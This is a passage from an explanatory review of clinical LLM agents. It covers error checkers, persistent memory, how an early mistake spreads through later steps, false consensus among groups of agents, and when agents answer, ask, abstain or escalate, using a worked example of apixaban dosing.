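|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 30 |
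| Errors left | 40 | 70 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 57% | 40% |

Repeating the same check won't solve this. A second round might catch some of the 20 visible errors that the first missed, but at least 50 errors will always remain, and each round can add false alarms.

The result also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a clinician reviews each flagged recommendation and decides correctly, a false alarm only wastes time. But if the agent rewrites whatever the checker flags, it may make good advice worse. Suppose it corrects every flagged error but, in the worst case, also turns every false alarm into a new error. If the checker can detect every type of error, the total is 85 errors (40 missed plus 45 new), which is still fewer than the 100 without a checker. If half of the errors are of types it cannot detect, the total is 115, which is worse than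 using no checker.

A checker of the same quality also becomes less useful as the agent improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the checker catches 12 errors and raises 49 false alarms. This is one reason a review step that helps a weak model can harm a strong one. A hospital that switches to a better model should therefore test the checker again.

### Which checks bring new information

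A check helps most when it can give the model new information. A fresh search for creatinine can return a newer result. Listing the orders in the record can reveal that one is missing. A failed query at least shows that the query was wrong, and an agent can often fix it. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that work this way. One writes code to map dengue fever and revises it when it fails. Another checks its analysis of genes against 18 biological databases. A chatbot for pilgrims to Mecca uses a second agent to check medical statements against a collection of verified facts.

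These signals reveal only the mistakes that the outside source can detect. EHRAgent, for example, got no warning when a program ran without errors but returned a wrong answer. In their review of 43 systems, Njei and colleagues also found that researchers had tested most of them in simulations or laboratories and had rarely measured safety or patient outcomes. Their definition of an agent included self-correction, so the review doesn't show how common self-correction is in medical software generally.

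Fixed rules and calculators provide a different kind of independent check. MEDIC, which standardizes directions for taking a drug, blocks suggestions whose details conflict, regardless of the language model's output. But rules and calculators can still give wrong results if their inputs are wrong. A calculator that receives the old creatinine of 1.1 will confirm the wrong apixaban dose every time, so the software should fetch the value directly from the record instead of using the one in the agent's draft.

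A second model from another company may supply knowledge that the first lacks, or correctly interpret a result that the first misinterpreted, but it adds no new facts about the patient unless it can search the record. The evidence from NOHARM and the eye cases suggests that adding such a model helps if the model that gives the final answer is strong.

A model that reviews its own answer mostly reaches the same conclusion again. It can still catch a slip visible in the text, such as a missing follow-up date or a plan that contradicts a note the agent has already retrieved. In the adrenal case, prompting the agent to compare each claim with its source might have exposed the mistake. This would not have helped with the apixaban dose, because the agent's draft matched every result it had found.

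## What does persistent memory add, and what can go wrong with it?

An agent that corrects a mistake in one run may repeat it in the next, because its context window is reset between runs. Persistent memory can prevent this and avoid much repeated work, but it can also carry a mistake from one run, or one patient, to the next.

### Four kinds of memory

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, March 2026) uses four terms from psychology for what an agent can remember. The table matches them to examples based on the apixaban case.

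| What the agent holds | Du's term | Example | Whom a mistake can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the current run | Working memory | The creatinine results it has just retrieved | This patient, in this run |
| Stored facts about a patient | Semantic memory | "Takes apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" | This patient, in later runs |
| Stored past cases | Episodic memory | The steps and answer from an earlier dosing request | Later patients with similar requests |
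| Stored instructions | Procedural memory | "Look for the newest creatinine before choosing a dose" | Potentially every later patient |

The match is approximate because Du's semantic memory is general knowledge distilled from separate events. A dose stored with the visit at which a doctor chose it would therefore count as episodic memory.

The patient record is separate from the agent's persistent memory, so an agent without such memory can still look up last year's creatinine. A stored fact about a patient is therefore either a copy of something in the record or a conclusion the agent drew from it. A copy saves searching, which helps when a record runs to millions of tokens, but it can go out of date. Stored past cases and instructions can add information that no patient's record contains, such as the hospital's own code for breathing rate.

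### Reading from memory and writing to it

Du describes an agent with memory in two equations. The agent chooses an action by reading:

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, such as a clinician's question or a test result, and Mₜ is everything in memory at that step. The function R selects the memories relevant to the input. The policy π_θ, a language model with parameters θ, takes the input, the selected memories and the current goals gₜ, and produces the action aₜ.

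The software then updates the memory:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The function U takes the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's feedback oₜ, and any signal rₜ of how well the action worked. It may add, merge, summarize or delete records. The agent reads the resulting memory, Mₜ₊₁, at the next step.

Writing to memory is the riskier operation because the agent acts on what it has stored and then stores the results of those actions. Suppose the agent in the apixaban case finds only the old creatinine result of 1.1 and recommends 5 mg. Without memory, the next run may well find the newer result. But if the software has stored "kidney function checked, 5 mg is correct", the next run may not search. It would then recommend 5 mg again and store another record with the same conclusion. Du warns that a single bad write can affect many later steps.

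Reading from memory may fail more often. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in personalized healthcare, analyzed failures in three memory systems and attributed about 40% of them to searches that did not return the key facts. Only about 12% came from faulty reasoning about the right facts. Performance also declined later in the test, after the systems had accumulated more memories. A better search can still find a missed record, but a wrong record stays in memory until someone removes it.

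### Instructions learned from failed tasks

In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave an agent a simple procedural memory. When the agent failed a task, a language model received the task, the agent's answer and the grading result, and wrote an instruction of one to three sentences. The software added this instruction to the agent's standing prompt, so the agent read all the stored instructions before each later task.

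The agent used GPT-4.1, a model since superseded. With better tools and a new prompt, it completed 91% of the original 300 MedAgentBench tasks without memory and 98% with it.

The test tasks were only partly separate from the tasks the instructions came from. Chen and colleagues drew the instructions from five failed tasks in each category where the agent had failed, and kept the others for testing. But all 300 tasks come from ten templates, so a test task could be the same request about a different patient. Chen and colleagues also give no separate score for the test tasks. If the 98% covers all 300 tasks, memory corrected 21 failures, and the instructions may have come from some of those same tasks.

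One of the instructions came from a task to find a patient's latest HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and order a new test if the result was more than a year old. The request did not cover patients with no result. The new instruction, added after a failure, was to treat a missing result as an old one and order the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordering nothing was also a reasonable interpretation, so the agent had learned a convention of this benchmark rather than a medical fact. Learning conventions could still be useful, because clinics have their own.

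Adding the HbA1c instruction to the prompt also stopped the agent from ordering follow-up potassium tests for patients whose potassium level was normal. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent was learning how people phrase requests. But an instruction that happens to improve an unrelated task could just as easily make one worse.

They then tested the agent on 300 new tasks from ten new templates, and it completed 88.67%. They don't report a score for the agent without memory on these tasks, so the result suggests that the agent as a whole can handle unfamiliar requests, but not that the stored instructions help.

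### Experience with simulated patients

Agent Hospital, a 2024 simulation, was an earlier attempt to give agents experience on a larger scale. Language models play the doctors, nurses and patients, and the doctor agent treats thousands of virtual cases, according to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025). The software stores validated cases in a library and keeps a separate collection of validated principles drawn from the agent's errors, according to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025). For a new patient, it retrieves similar cases and principles as examples, and the model's parameters never change.

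A simulation can give feedback that a hospital can't, because its designers know which disease each simulated patient has. For the same reason, good results in simulation are weak evidence about real patients, and *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) cautions that they do not establish clinical validity.

*MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) tested more carefully whether experience carries over to new cases. A doctor agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis and plan. Another model grades the result and may write a short rule, for example about what to do or avoid in a given situation. The software retrieves the three most relevant rules before each later decision. After building up its memory on 500 cases, the agent treated 200 others. It needed 0.915 fewer turns per case than the same model without memory, and its overall score (utility) was 0.0483 higher.

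Utility combines quality and cost:

U = 0.6S − 0.2(T/10) − 0.1(E/3) − 0.1R

S is the quality of the diagnosis, evidence and plan on a scale from 0 to 1. T is the number of turns, E is the number of tests, and R is the share of tests that returned nothing. The reduction in turns adds about 0.018 to utility (0.2 × 0.0915), which is more than a third of the gain. If the use of tests did not change, the rest came from an increase in S of about 0.05.

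The agent with memory had another advantage because it kept storing rules during the final 200 cases, based on the grades it received, and could apply what it learned from early test cases to later ones. Clinicians could rarely give an agent such prompt and reliable feedback.

### Summaries of long records

An agent can also lose information within a single run. When the history of a long search is about to fill the context window, the software may have the model summarize it. *AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with hospital records from two research databases. The agents had to search a patient's raw record and predict what came next in their care, including diagnoses, laboratory tests and prescriptions.

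In ReSum, each summary replaces the history before it. Liao and colleagues argue that this works poorly in medicine, because an early result may look irrelevant until a later one shows its significance, by which time the summary has dropped it. In their method, RetroSum, the model regularly rereads the whole history and writes a new summary, and the agent keeps the original history as well. A further version adds lessons that the model wrote after comparing its answers on training cases with the correct ones. The table shows average F1 scores for common conditions.

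| Model | No summary | ReSum | RetroSum | RetroSum with stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.243 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.243 | 0.261 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.261 | 0.288 |

ReSum helped the two Qwen models but made Grok-4.1-fast worse. Grok's performance dropped most in choosing laboratory tests, where its score fell from 0.186 to 0.088. Agents that used ReSum often reached the limit of 100 turns, apparently because they kept searching for information that the summary had left out.

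RetroSum's stored lessons improved every model in the table, but another method, ReasoningBank, had mixed results. It raised the larger Qwen model's score from 0.180 to 0.234 and lowered the smaller one's from 0.159 to 0.140. RetroSum's lessons also seem to help less with unfamiliar cases. They added 0.016 to the smaller Qwen model's score on common conditions, 0.011 on rare ones and 0.004 on an older database with a different structure. The best score, 0.288, is still low, perhaps partly because competent doctors would not always order the same tests.

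### How agents repeat stored mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new request closely resembles one in an agent's store of past cases, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, which they call experience following. This is useful if the stored answer was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and the software may then store the new wrong answer as another example.

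One of the three agents studied was EHRAgent, which writes code. It started with 100 solved questions in memory and worked through 2,392 more. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so its scores are much lower than those of the original EHRAgent, which used GPT-4.

| Rule for memory | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9% | 100 |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 2,411 |
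| Store answers that a language model approves | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Store only correct answers | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| Store only correct answers, delete unhelpful records | 42.7% | 784 |
| Store only correct answers, delete unhelpful or rarely used records | 42.9% | 248 |

The agent did worse when it stored every record than when it stored none. It answered only about 312 questions correctly when it stored them all, so about 2,000 of the 2,311 records it added must have contained wrong answers.

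Adding new records only when a language model approved them nearly doubled the agent's accuracy compared with a fixed memory, even though most of the approved records were wrong. The model approved 1,781 records, but the agent gave only about 750 correct answers, which means at least 58% of the approvals were mistaken. Some of the wrong records may still have helped, for instance by showing which table to search. A driving agent, one of the three tested, did worse with this rule, succeeding in 37.0% of cases compared with 40.5% with a fixed memory.

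Under the rule for unhelpful records, the software deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it more than a set number of times and its answers on those occasions were poor on average. This can remove an example that is correct in itself but misleading for the questions it resembles. The rule for rarely used records mainly saves space. Xiong and colleagues' formula for combining the two rules would delete a record only if it met both conditions, which would leave more records than either rule alone. But the combined rule left the fewest, so the software evidently deleted records that met either condition.

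These rules depend on reliable judgments of which answers are correct. Xiong and colleagues used an answer key in place of a careful human reviewer. When a language model judged which records to store and delete, deleting the unhelpful ones lowered the accuracy of the third agent, which detects network intrusions, from 60.7% to 53.1%. A hospital has no answer key for new patients, and its clinicians will sometimes approve a wrong answer, so the 42.7% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

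### Outdated facts and lost uncertainty

According to *MedCache* (2026), the main memory failure in agents that follow patients over time is that they cannot tell which stored facts are still current. Suppose a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy later passes a supervised allergy test, and the hospital removes the entry. An agent that stored the allergy a year ago may still advise against penicillin. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an agent relying on an old allergy list may recommend a drug that has since caused the patient a severe reaction.

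An agent can also store an old value as if it were new. *ART* (2026), an analysis of failures on MedAgentBench, reports that agents did not consistently select the most recent valid result, sometimes because they had not asked the software to sort results by date.

Du recommends that software attach a date and source to each memory, prefer newer memories and flag contradictions. Preferring newer memories is not enough in medicine, since a severe reaction from 20 years ago may matter more than a recent note of "no known allergies". For doses, allergies and test results, a safer design is to store where the fact is in the patient's record and have the agent look it up each time.

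Repeated summarizing can also gradually remove detail, which Du calls summarization drift. A doctor might write "possible penicillin allergy: rash at age four, mother unsure of the drug". One summary might shorten this to "possible penicillin allergy", and the next to "penicillin allergy". If, hypothetically, each summary had a 90% chance of keeping the word "possible", the word would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries. Keeping the original text outside the context window would let the agent or a clinician check it.

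Doctors faced similar problems long before agents. Many begin a note by copying the previous one, so "day 2 of antibiotics" can remain in the chart for a week. Copied text appears in a signed note, where colleagues may notice it, while an agent's memory may enter the context without any clinician seeing it. But software can label every memory with its source and date, which busy doctors seldom do for copied sentences. None of the memory studies above compared agent memory with copied notes, so they don't show which spreads more errors. The problems may also combine, because an agent that reads five notes repeating one doctor's mistake could count them as five pieces of evidence and store the conclusion.

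### One patient's facts in another patient's case

An agent that stores past cases can also mix up patients. If it retrieves an earlier case as an example, its context contains facts about two people, and the model may attribute the earlier patient's kidney function or allergy to the current one. If an agent that writes code copies a patient's identification number from an old program, the new program would return the wrong patient's results without an error message.

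Such a mix-up is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues print a request about patient S6474456 next to the agent's reasoning about patient S1023381, probably because the two came from different runs. Software can reduce the risk by removing names, numbers and dates from past cases before storing them, and by checking that every tool call uses the current patient's number. Neither step would stop a model from copying a detail such as "has one kidney" from a past case, so a reviewer still has to check the answer's facts against the current patient's record.

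### Behavior that changes after testing

Suppose a hospital tests an agent in January with an empty memory, and by June the agent has stored 200 instructions. The model and tools are the same, but the January results no longer describe how the agent behaves. The HbA1c instruction shows that adding even one instruction can change the agent's behavior on a task not mentioned in it. These changes in behavior also complicate regulation.

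A wrong lesson can also keep an agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it. In Du's example, an agent concludes that a certain request to a program always fails, stops making it, and so never discovers the mistake. A clinical agent could similarly learn that a test is "usually unhelpful", stop suggesting it, and see no further results that might prove otherwise. Du suggests requiring each lesson to cite the specific events behind it and letting lessons expire if nothing confirms them.

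Chen and colleagues want physicians to oversee what an agent learns, and each memory to be versioned and traceable to a particular correction. A hospital could go further and keep the memory fixed during ordinary use. Staff would collect proposed additions, review them and release them together after repeating the original tests. Zhang's evaluation includes a check of this kind, which retests earlier types of case after an update to see whether performance has fallen. The agent would learn more slowly with a fixed memory, but the hospital would know which version it had tested.

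### Privacy, retention and correction

A memory that contains patient information needs the same protection as the medical record, and it can weaken the record's safeguards. For example, an agent that helps a psychiatrist might store a summary that later appears in the context of an agent helping a dermatologist, who has no reason to see it. Du recommends encryption, limits on which users can access each memory, automatic removal of identifying details, and set retention periods. Deliberately altered records or memories can also mislead an agent, so a hospital has to control who can change them.

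Du notes that deleting a memory requires removing every copy, including those in backups and in the index that the software uses to search by similarity. If a developer has trained the model on the memories, deleting the stored text does not remove what the model learned. Researchers are working on ways to remove such information, a field called machine unlearning, but Du considers them far from ready for practical use.

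Deleting an agent's old memories protects privacy and removes outdated facts, but if a patient has already been harmed, it may also leave investigators unable to reconstruct why the agent gave its advice. One solution is to block the agent's access to old memories while keeping a restricted copy for investigations for a limited time.

Correcting an error takes similar care. If a laboratory withdraws a creatinine result because it belonged to another patient, staff can correct the patient record, but the agent may have stored the result, a summary that mentions it and a dose based on it. If each memory lists the record entries it came from, the software can find all three and remove or flag them for review. Without those links, someone has to search for every conclusion drawn from the wrong result, including any general lesson that no longer mentions the patient.

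## How does an early mistake spread through later steps?

Memory can carry a mistake into later runs, but a mistake can also spread within a single run. In error propagation, a mistake at one step becomes a premise of the steps that follow, so an agent can carry out every later step correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

### The faulty apixaban run

In the correct apixaban run, the agent read the woman's old creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL in a cardiology note, then searched the laboratory results and found a newer value of 1.7. In the faulty run below, the first four steps are the same, but the agent skips that search. The agent now also has an ordering tool and a persistent memory.

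| Step | What the agent does | Why it looks right | Check that could catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accepts the creatinine of 1.1 from August 2025 | The value is real and belongs to this patient | Search the laboratory results, newest first |
| 6 | Counts one condition (age) out of three | The count is correct for 1.1 | Use a calculator that fetches the latest creatinine itself |
| 7 | Chooses 5 mg twice daily | The label recommends 5 mg when only one condition applies | Repeat the dosing rule with values fetched separately |
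| 8 | Writes a note with the age, weight, creatinine and dose | Every value has a source | Compare each value and date with the newest entry in the record |
| 9 | Prepares the order | The order matches the note | Show the clinician the latest creatinine and its date beside the order |
| 10 | Stores "kidney function checked, 5 mg is correct" | The memory matches the order | Store a link to the laboratory result instead of the conclusion |

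The agent makes its only mistake at step 5, and the later steps follow correctly from the creatinine of 1.1. A reviewer who compares the order with the note, or the dose with the label, will find that they match, because neither comparison involves the creatinine of 1.7. The mistake also becomes harder to see with each step. The note still gives the creatinine, perhaps with its date, but the order contains only a drug and a dose. Since 5 mg is the usual dose, software that looks for unusual doses would not flag it.

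*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns a different kind of check to each stage of an agent's work: validation of inputs, verification of plans, safeguards on actions, diagnostics during reflection, and logging throughout. The faulty run would pass several of these checks, because the plan obeys the dosing rule and the agent has permission to prepare orders. The log would contain everything needed to find the mistake, but someone would have to notice the missing search. Input validation would help if it tested how old the creatinine result was as well as whether it was genuine.

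According to *ART*, agents on MedAgentBench sometimes made this kind of retrieval mistake, reporting that a patient had no recent potassium result when the record contained one. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an agent on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The agent made errors on 12.2% of 469 questions, slightly less often than experts disagreed with each other (13.6%), but its errors were more serious on average. Reviewers checked the citations in a sample of 96 answers and found 18 with no support at all. In 83% of these 18, the agent had not retrieved all the relevant documents.

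### The arithmetic of long runs

If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. PhysicianBench tasks average 27 tool calls, so t = 27 is a reasonable example.

| Success rate per step | Runs of 27 steps with no error | Length at which fewer than half of runs are free of error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 58% | 35 steps |
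| 99% | 76% | 69 steps |
| 99.8% | 95% | 347 steps |

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The length H at which the success rate falls to s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A small improvement in accuracy per step therefore allows much longer runs. For example, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% doubles the length of the run. Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes accuracy stays constant from step to step and the model never corrects itself.

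Ord proposed a continuous version of this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task. The success rate then declines exponentially with the length of the task, and tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

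In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk of failure at each step instead falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is about 3%, even though the risk within each task has not changed.

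Zhao argues that repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate these explanations, under assumptions that existing data can't confirm. A hospital should therefore not conclude that an agent is safer late in a run just because long runs fail less often than the simple formula predicts.

### Recovery and shared causes

Real runs can go better than the formula predicts because agents correct some of their errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,259 runs on websites and desktop software. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. On the web tasks, they recovered from only 66 of 201 (33%).

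If a clinical agent had a 2% error rate per step and recovered from 52% of its errors, about 77% of its 27-step runs would end with no uncorrected error, compared with 58% if it never recovered. But that recovery rate may not apply to clinical work. In one of the web runs, the agent typed a departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem at the next step and later returned to the airline's site. The faulty apixaban run gives the agent no such signal, because a dose based on an old result looks the same on the screen as one based on a new result.

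Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The models had all the information they needed, and most got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. When the researchers put wrong answers into the conversation history, the models made more mistakes later.

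Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect, so it may matter less for current agents. But better reasoning doesn't correct a wrong premise. A model that makes one mistake in a sum and then adds every later number correctly will still get the wrong total, just as the apixaban agent applies the dosing rule correctly to the wrong creatinine value.

Steps that share a premise also don't fail independently. The faulty run contains one mistake but produces a wrong dose, note, order and memory. If each of these had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong about once in six million runs. If they all depend on the same creatinine value, and the agent has a 2% chance of choosing the wrong value, all four are wrong about once in 50 runs.

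When errors share a cause, they can be concentrated in fewer runs. At 2% per step, a run of 27 steps contains 0.54 wrong steps on average. If wrong steps always came in groups of four with a single cause, at most 13.5% of runs could contain any errors, but each of those runs would contain several wrong results that appear to confirm one another. Shared causes also affect how to read benchmark results. In PhysicianBench, for example, Liu and colleagues found that most documentation failures in the two models they compared in detail followed from earlier errors.

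### Faults added to written reasoning

Researchers can study which faults do the most damage by adding them deliberately. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (September 2026), Zhu, Tang and colleagues used the model Qwen3-32B to write reasoning for questions from three medical datasets, including one on the severity of illness in older patients. They then altered the reasoning in seven ways, such as shuffling steps, deleting key steps or multiplying numbers by a random factor between 2 and 10. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, graded the results.

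Inserting irrelevant steps, or replacing steps with reasoning about a different question, lowered the quality score by 27% to 51%. Changing numbers or deleting key steps lowered it by only 4% to 7%. Zhu, Tang and colleagues conclude that changes to the structure of reasoning harm it more than individual factual errors do.

This conclusion depends heavily on how they calculate the score:

V = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰ˢ)

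Here S is a weighted sum of good qualities minus a weighted sum of faults. Coherence has 30% of the positive weight, while agreement with the correct answer has 10%. If a piece of reasoning gets perfect marks for everything except its answer, which is completely wrong, S falls from 1 to 0.9, but V only falls from 0.99995 to 0.99988. V can therefore be almost the same for a right answer and a wrong one if the reasoning is otherwise convincing.

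The researchers also edited finished texts and graded them again. They did not have an agent continue from the altered step, so a changed number could not affect a later calculation or order. Their results show that the grader penalizes disordered text much more than a wrong number, but not that a wrong number does less harm to a patient. Errors added at the end lowered the score more than errors added at the beginning, but this may not apply to a live agent, because it has more steps in which to build on an early mistake.

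Zhu, Tang and colleagues found many cases that resemble the faulty apixaban run. They sorted about 87,000 pieces of reasoning into groups, and 12.4% fell into one they call "coherent but wrong". This group averaged a quality score of 0.942, but its answers agreed poorly with the correct ones.

Three geriatricians each rated 300 pieces of reasoning without knowing the automated scores. Two of the geriatricians' rankings agreed moderately with those scores, and the third's agreed less. Agreement was also weaker on fabricated claims, which are the errors a clinician would most want an automated grader to find.

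### Faults added to running agents

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered what tools returned in 255 tasks derived from MedAgentBench, for instance by supplying outdated results or another patient's data, and let the agents continue. The nine configurations tested failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a fault, on tasks that each had solved without faults. All nine used small open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

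Some faults hid whether the agent's request had changed the record. For example, the record system might save an order but time out before confirming it. If the agent resends the order, the patient may have two orders for the same drug. In 60 tests of this situation, software that simply retried the request caused 51 duplicates with one version of Qwen3-8B.

The researchers' safeguard, MedGuard, works between the agent and its tools. It checks that a result is current and belongs to the right patient, and it looks for an existing order before trying again. In these tests, it caused no duplicates and raised success on the previously solved tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Checks built into the software also appear more reliable than instructions to the agent. In a separate comparison, agents with MedGuard did 14 to 19 points better than agents instructed to make similar checks themselves,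 for three of the four models tested.

MedGuard did not make every agent safer. On tasks that required changing the record, the number of runs that broke the benchmark's rules for the record rose from 125 to 174 out of 202 with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 22 to 71 with Phi-4-mini. MedGuard also failed all 60 tests with each of four models when the record system had saved an order but did not yet show it. A hospital whose systems take time to update would need another way to confirm orders, such as a unique number for each request.

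### Groups of agents that agree on a wrong answer

When several agents discuss a case, one agent's mistake can become a premise for the others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes an agent that repeats a false claim from one that adopts it, so that its own reasoning depends on the claim. The paper defines false consensus as a level of adoption across the agents that stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds, which excludes mistakes the group soon corrects.

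The largest medical study of the problem is MedAgentAudit, reported in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They ran six multi-agent systems on 14,400 cases made up of medical questions, some with images, while a separate model checked for ten types of failure. The multi-agent systems were more accurate than a single model in some combinations of model and dataset, but often less accurate where the single model was already strong.

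In one case, an agent correctly answered a question about a pathology image but described the specimen's label as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. Scoring only the first agent's answer would have missed the original error, because the answer itself was correct.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views instead of checking the evidence again | 98.42% |
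| The final answer relies on an agent's role, such as "radiologist", instead of evidence | 28.76% |
| An agent describes something that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| The group overrules a correct minority | 5.11% |

These shares are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 200 failures that the auditor had reported and rejected 48. They also found six failures among 200 cases that the auditor had cleared. Repeating an earlier view adds no independent support, but it is not always a fault, since that view may be right.

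Agents can agree on an answer but disagree on the reasoning behind it. In another case, three simulated specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for judging how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The agent that summarized the discussion treated this as a difference in terminology. A clinician who saw only the vote would have counted three supporting opinions, without knowing that at least one relied on a wrong rule.

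The way agents exchange information affects how easily errors spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that messages in ordinary language give an agent more ways to present an error as a valid result. A structured message could have separate fields for a creatinine result's value, date and source, so software could reject a result without a date. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that errors spread most easily when all agents share one pool of information, and that decentralized designs contained them better. It attributes resilience to how agents share information and not to the accuracy of individual agents. That probably goes too far, because a more accurate agent puts fewer errors into the pool.

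The agents in MedAgentAudit answered set questions and did not search patient records. Agents with search tools could check a disputed fact, which might reduce false consensus.

### Why mistakes last longer in clinical work

Delayed discovery also occurs outside medicine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. But a programmer can often run a test to expose the error and restore an earlier version of the program.

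The woman taking apixaban may feel well for weeks on the wrong dose. A bleed wouldn't prove that the dose was wrong, because patients on the right dose sometimes bleed too, and if she doesn't bleed, clinicians may never check the dose again. The agent therefore gets little feedback that could help it correct the mistake.

A doctor can cancel an order before the pharmacy dispenses the drug but can't undo doses the patient has already taken, so it's best to catch a mistake before the order takes effect. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, warn that errors can cascade through an agent's loop, and suggest requiring human approval before any action that alters the medical record. In the apixaban case, approval would help only if the doctor saw the latest creatinine, because the agent's note and order agree, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

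The note creates a further risk because other clinicians rely on it. A family doctor who reads "kidney function checked, 5 mg appropriate" has a reason to renew the prescription without repeating the search, especially if a hospital doctor has signed the note. The next agent may then find that the note, the renewed prescription and its own stored memory agree, although all three come from one missed laboratory result.

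## Do agents stop or ask for help when the evidence is missing or contradictory?

In the faulty apixaban run, the agent accepted a creatinine result that was almost 14 months old and carried on. If it had treated that result as missing, it could have asked the doctor for a newer one or declined to recommend a dose.

### Answering, asking, abstaining and escalating

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose among four actions. The table illustrates them with a patient who takes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The refill cases come from their work, and the supplement question is an invented example.

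| Action | What the agent does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Completes the task | The patient asks for a refill, and the request contains everything the agent needs |
| Ask | Requests a missing fact | The refill request does not state the dose |
| Abstain | Declines, because the evidence does not support an answer | A doctor asks whether a new supplement interferes with the drug, and the documents the agent may use do not mention it |
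| Escalate | Hands the case to a human who must act on it | After requesting the refill, the patient reports palpitations, a tremor and weight loss, which suggest too much thyroid hormone |

Abstaining and escalating are easy to confuse because the agent gives no answer in either case, but only escalating passes the case to a clinician. If a patient who requests a refill has a tremor, and the agent only replies that it can't process the refill, no clinician learns about the tremor. Escalation depends on someone at the hospital being responsible for receiving the case.

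### When a missing fact matters

An agent should not stop every time information is missing. The woman in the apixaban case met the age condition but not the weight condition, so her dose depended on her creatinine. If she had weighed 55 kg, she would have met both, and the rule would have given 2.5 mg whatever her creatinine was. A doctor might still want a kidney test, but the agent could apply the rule without one.

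*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make this distinction. Many clinical scores add up points and compare the total with a threshold T. If some items are unknown, the total could lie anywhere between a minimum, S_min, and a maximum, S_max. The known items are enough to answer the question if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T. Otherwise, when S_min < T ≤ S_max, the model should reply that it is unable to determine the answer.

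The researchers used 16 scoring systems and tested each model only on the systems it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models made almost no mistakes. The table shows how four of the eight models did on incomplete cases, first with an instruction to reason step by step, and then with an added instruction to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

| Model | Enough information: reasoning | Enough information: reasoning and caution | Too little information: reasoning | Too little information: reasoning and caution |
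|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 73% | 86% |

In 82% of the wrong answers, the model judged prematurely by assuming a plausible value for a missing item and reasoning from it. The agent made a similar error in the faulty apixaban run, where it used an old creatinine result as a plausible estimate of the current one.

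Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature judgments inevitably increases unnecessary abstention. Llama 4 Maverick fits this pattern, but Gemini 3 Pro made fewer premature judgments without abstaining on any case it could have decided. Each percentage is based on only about 20 to 30 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

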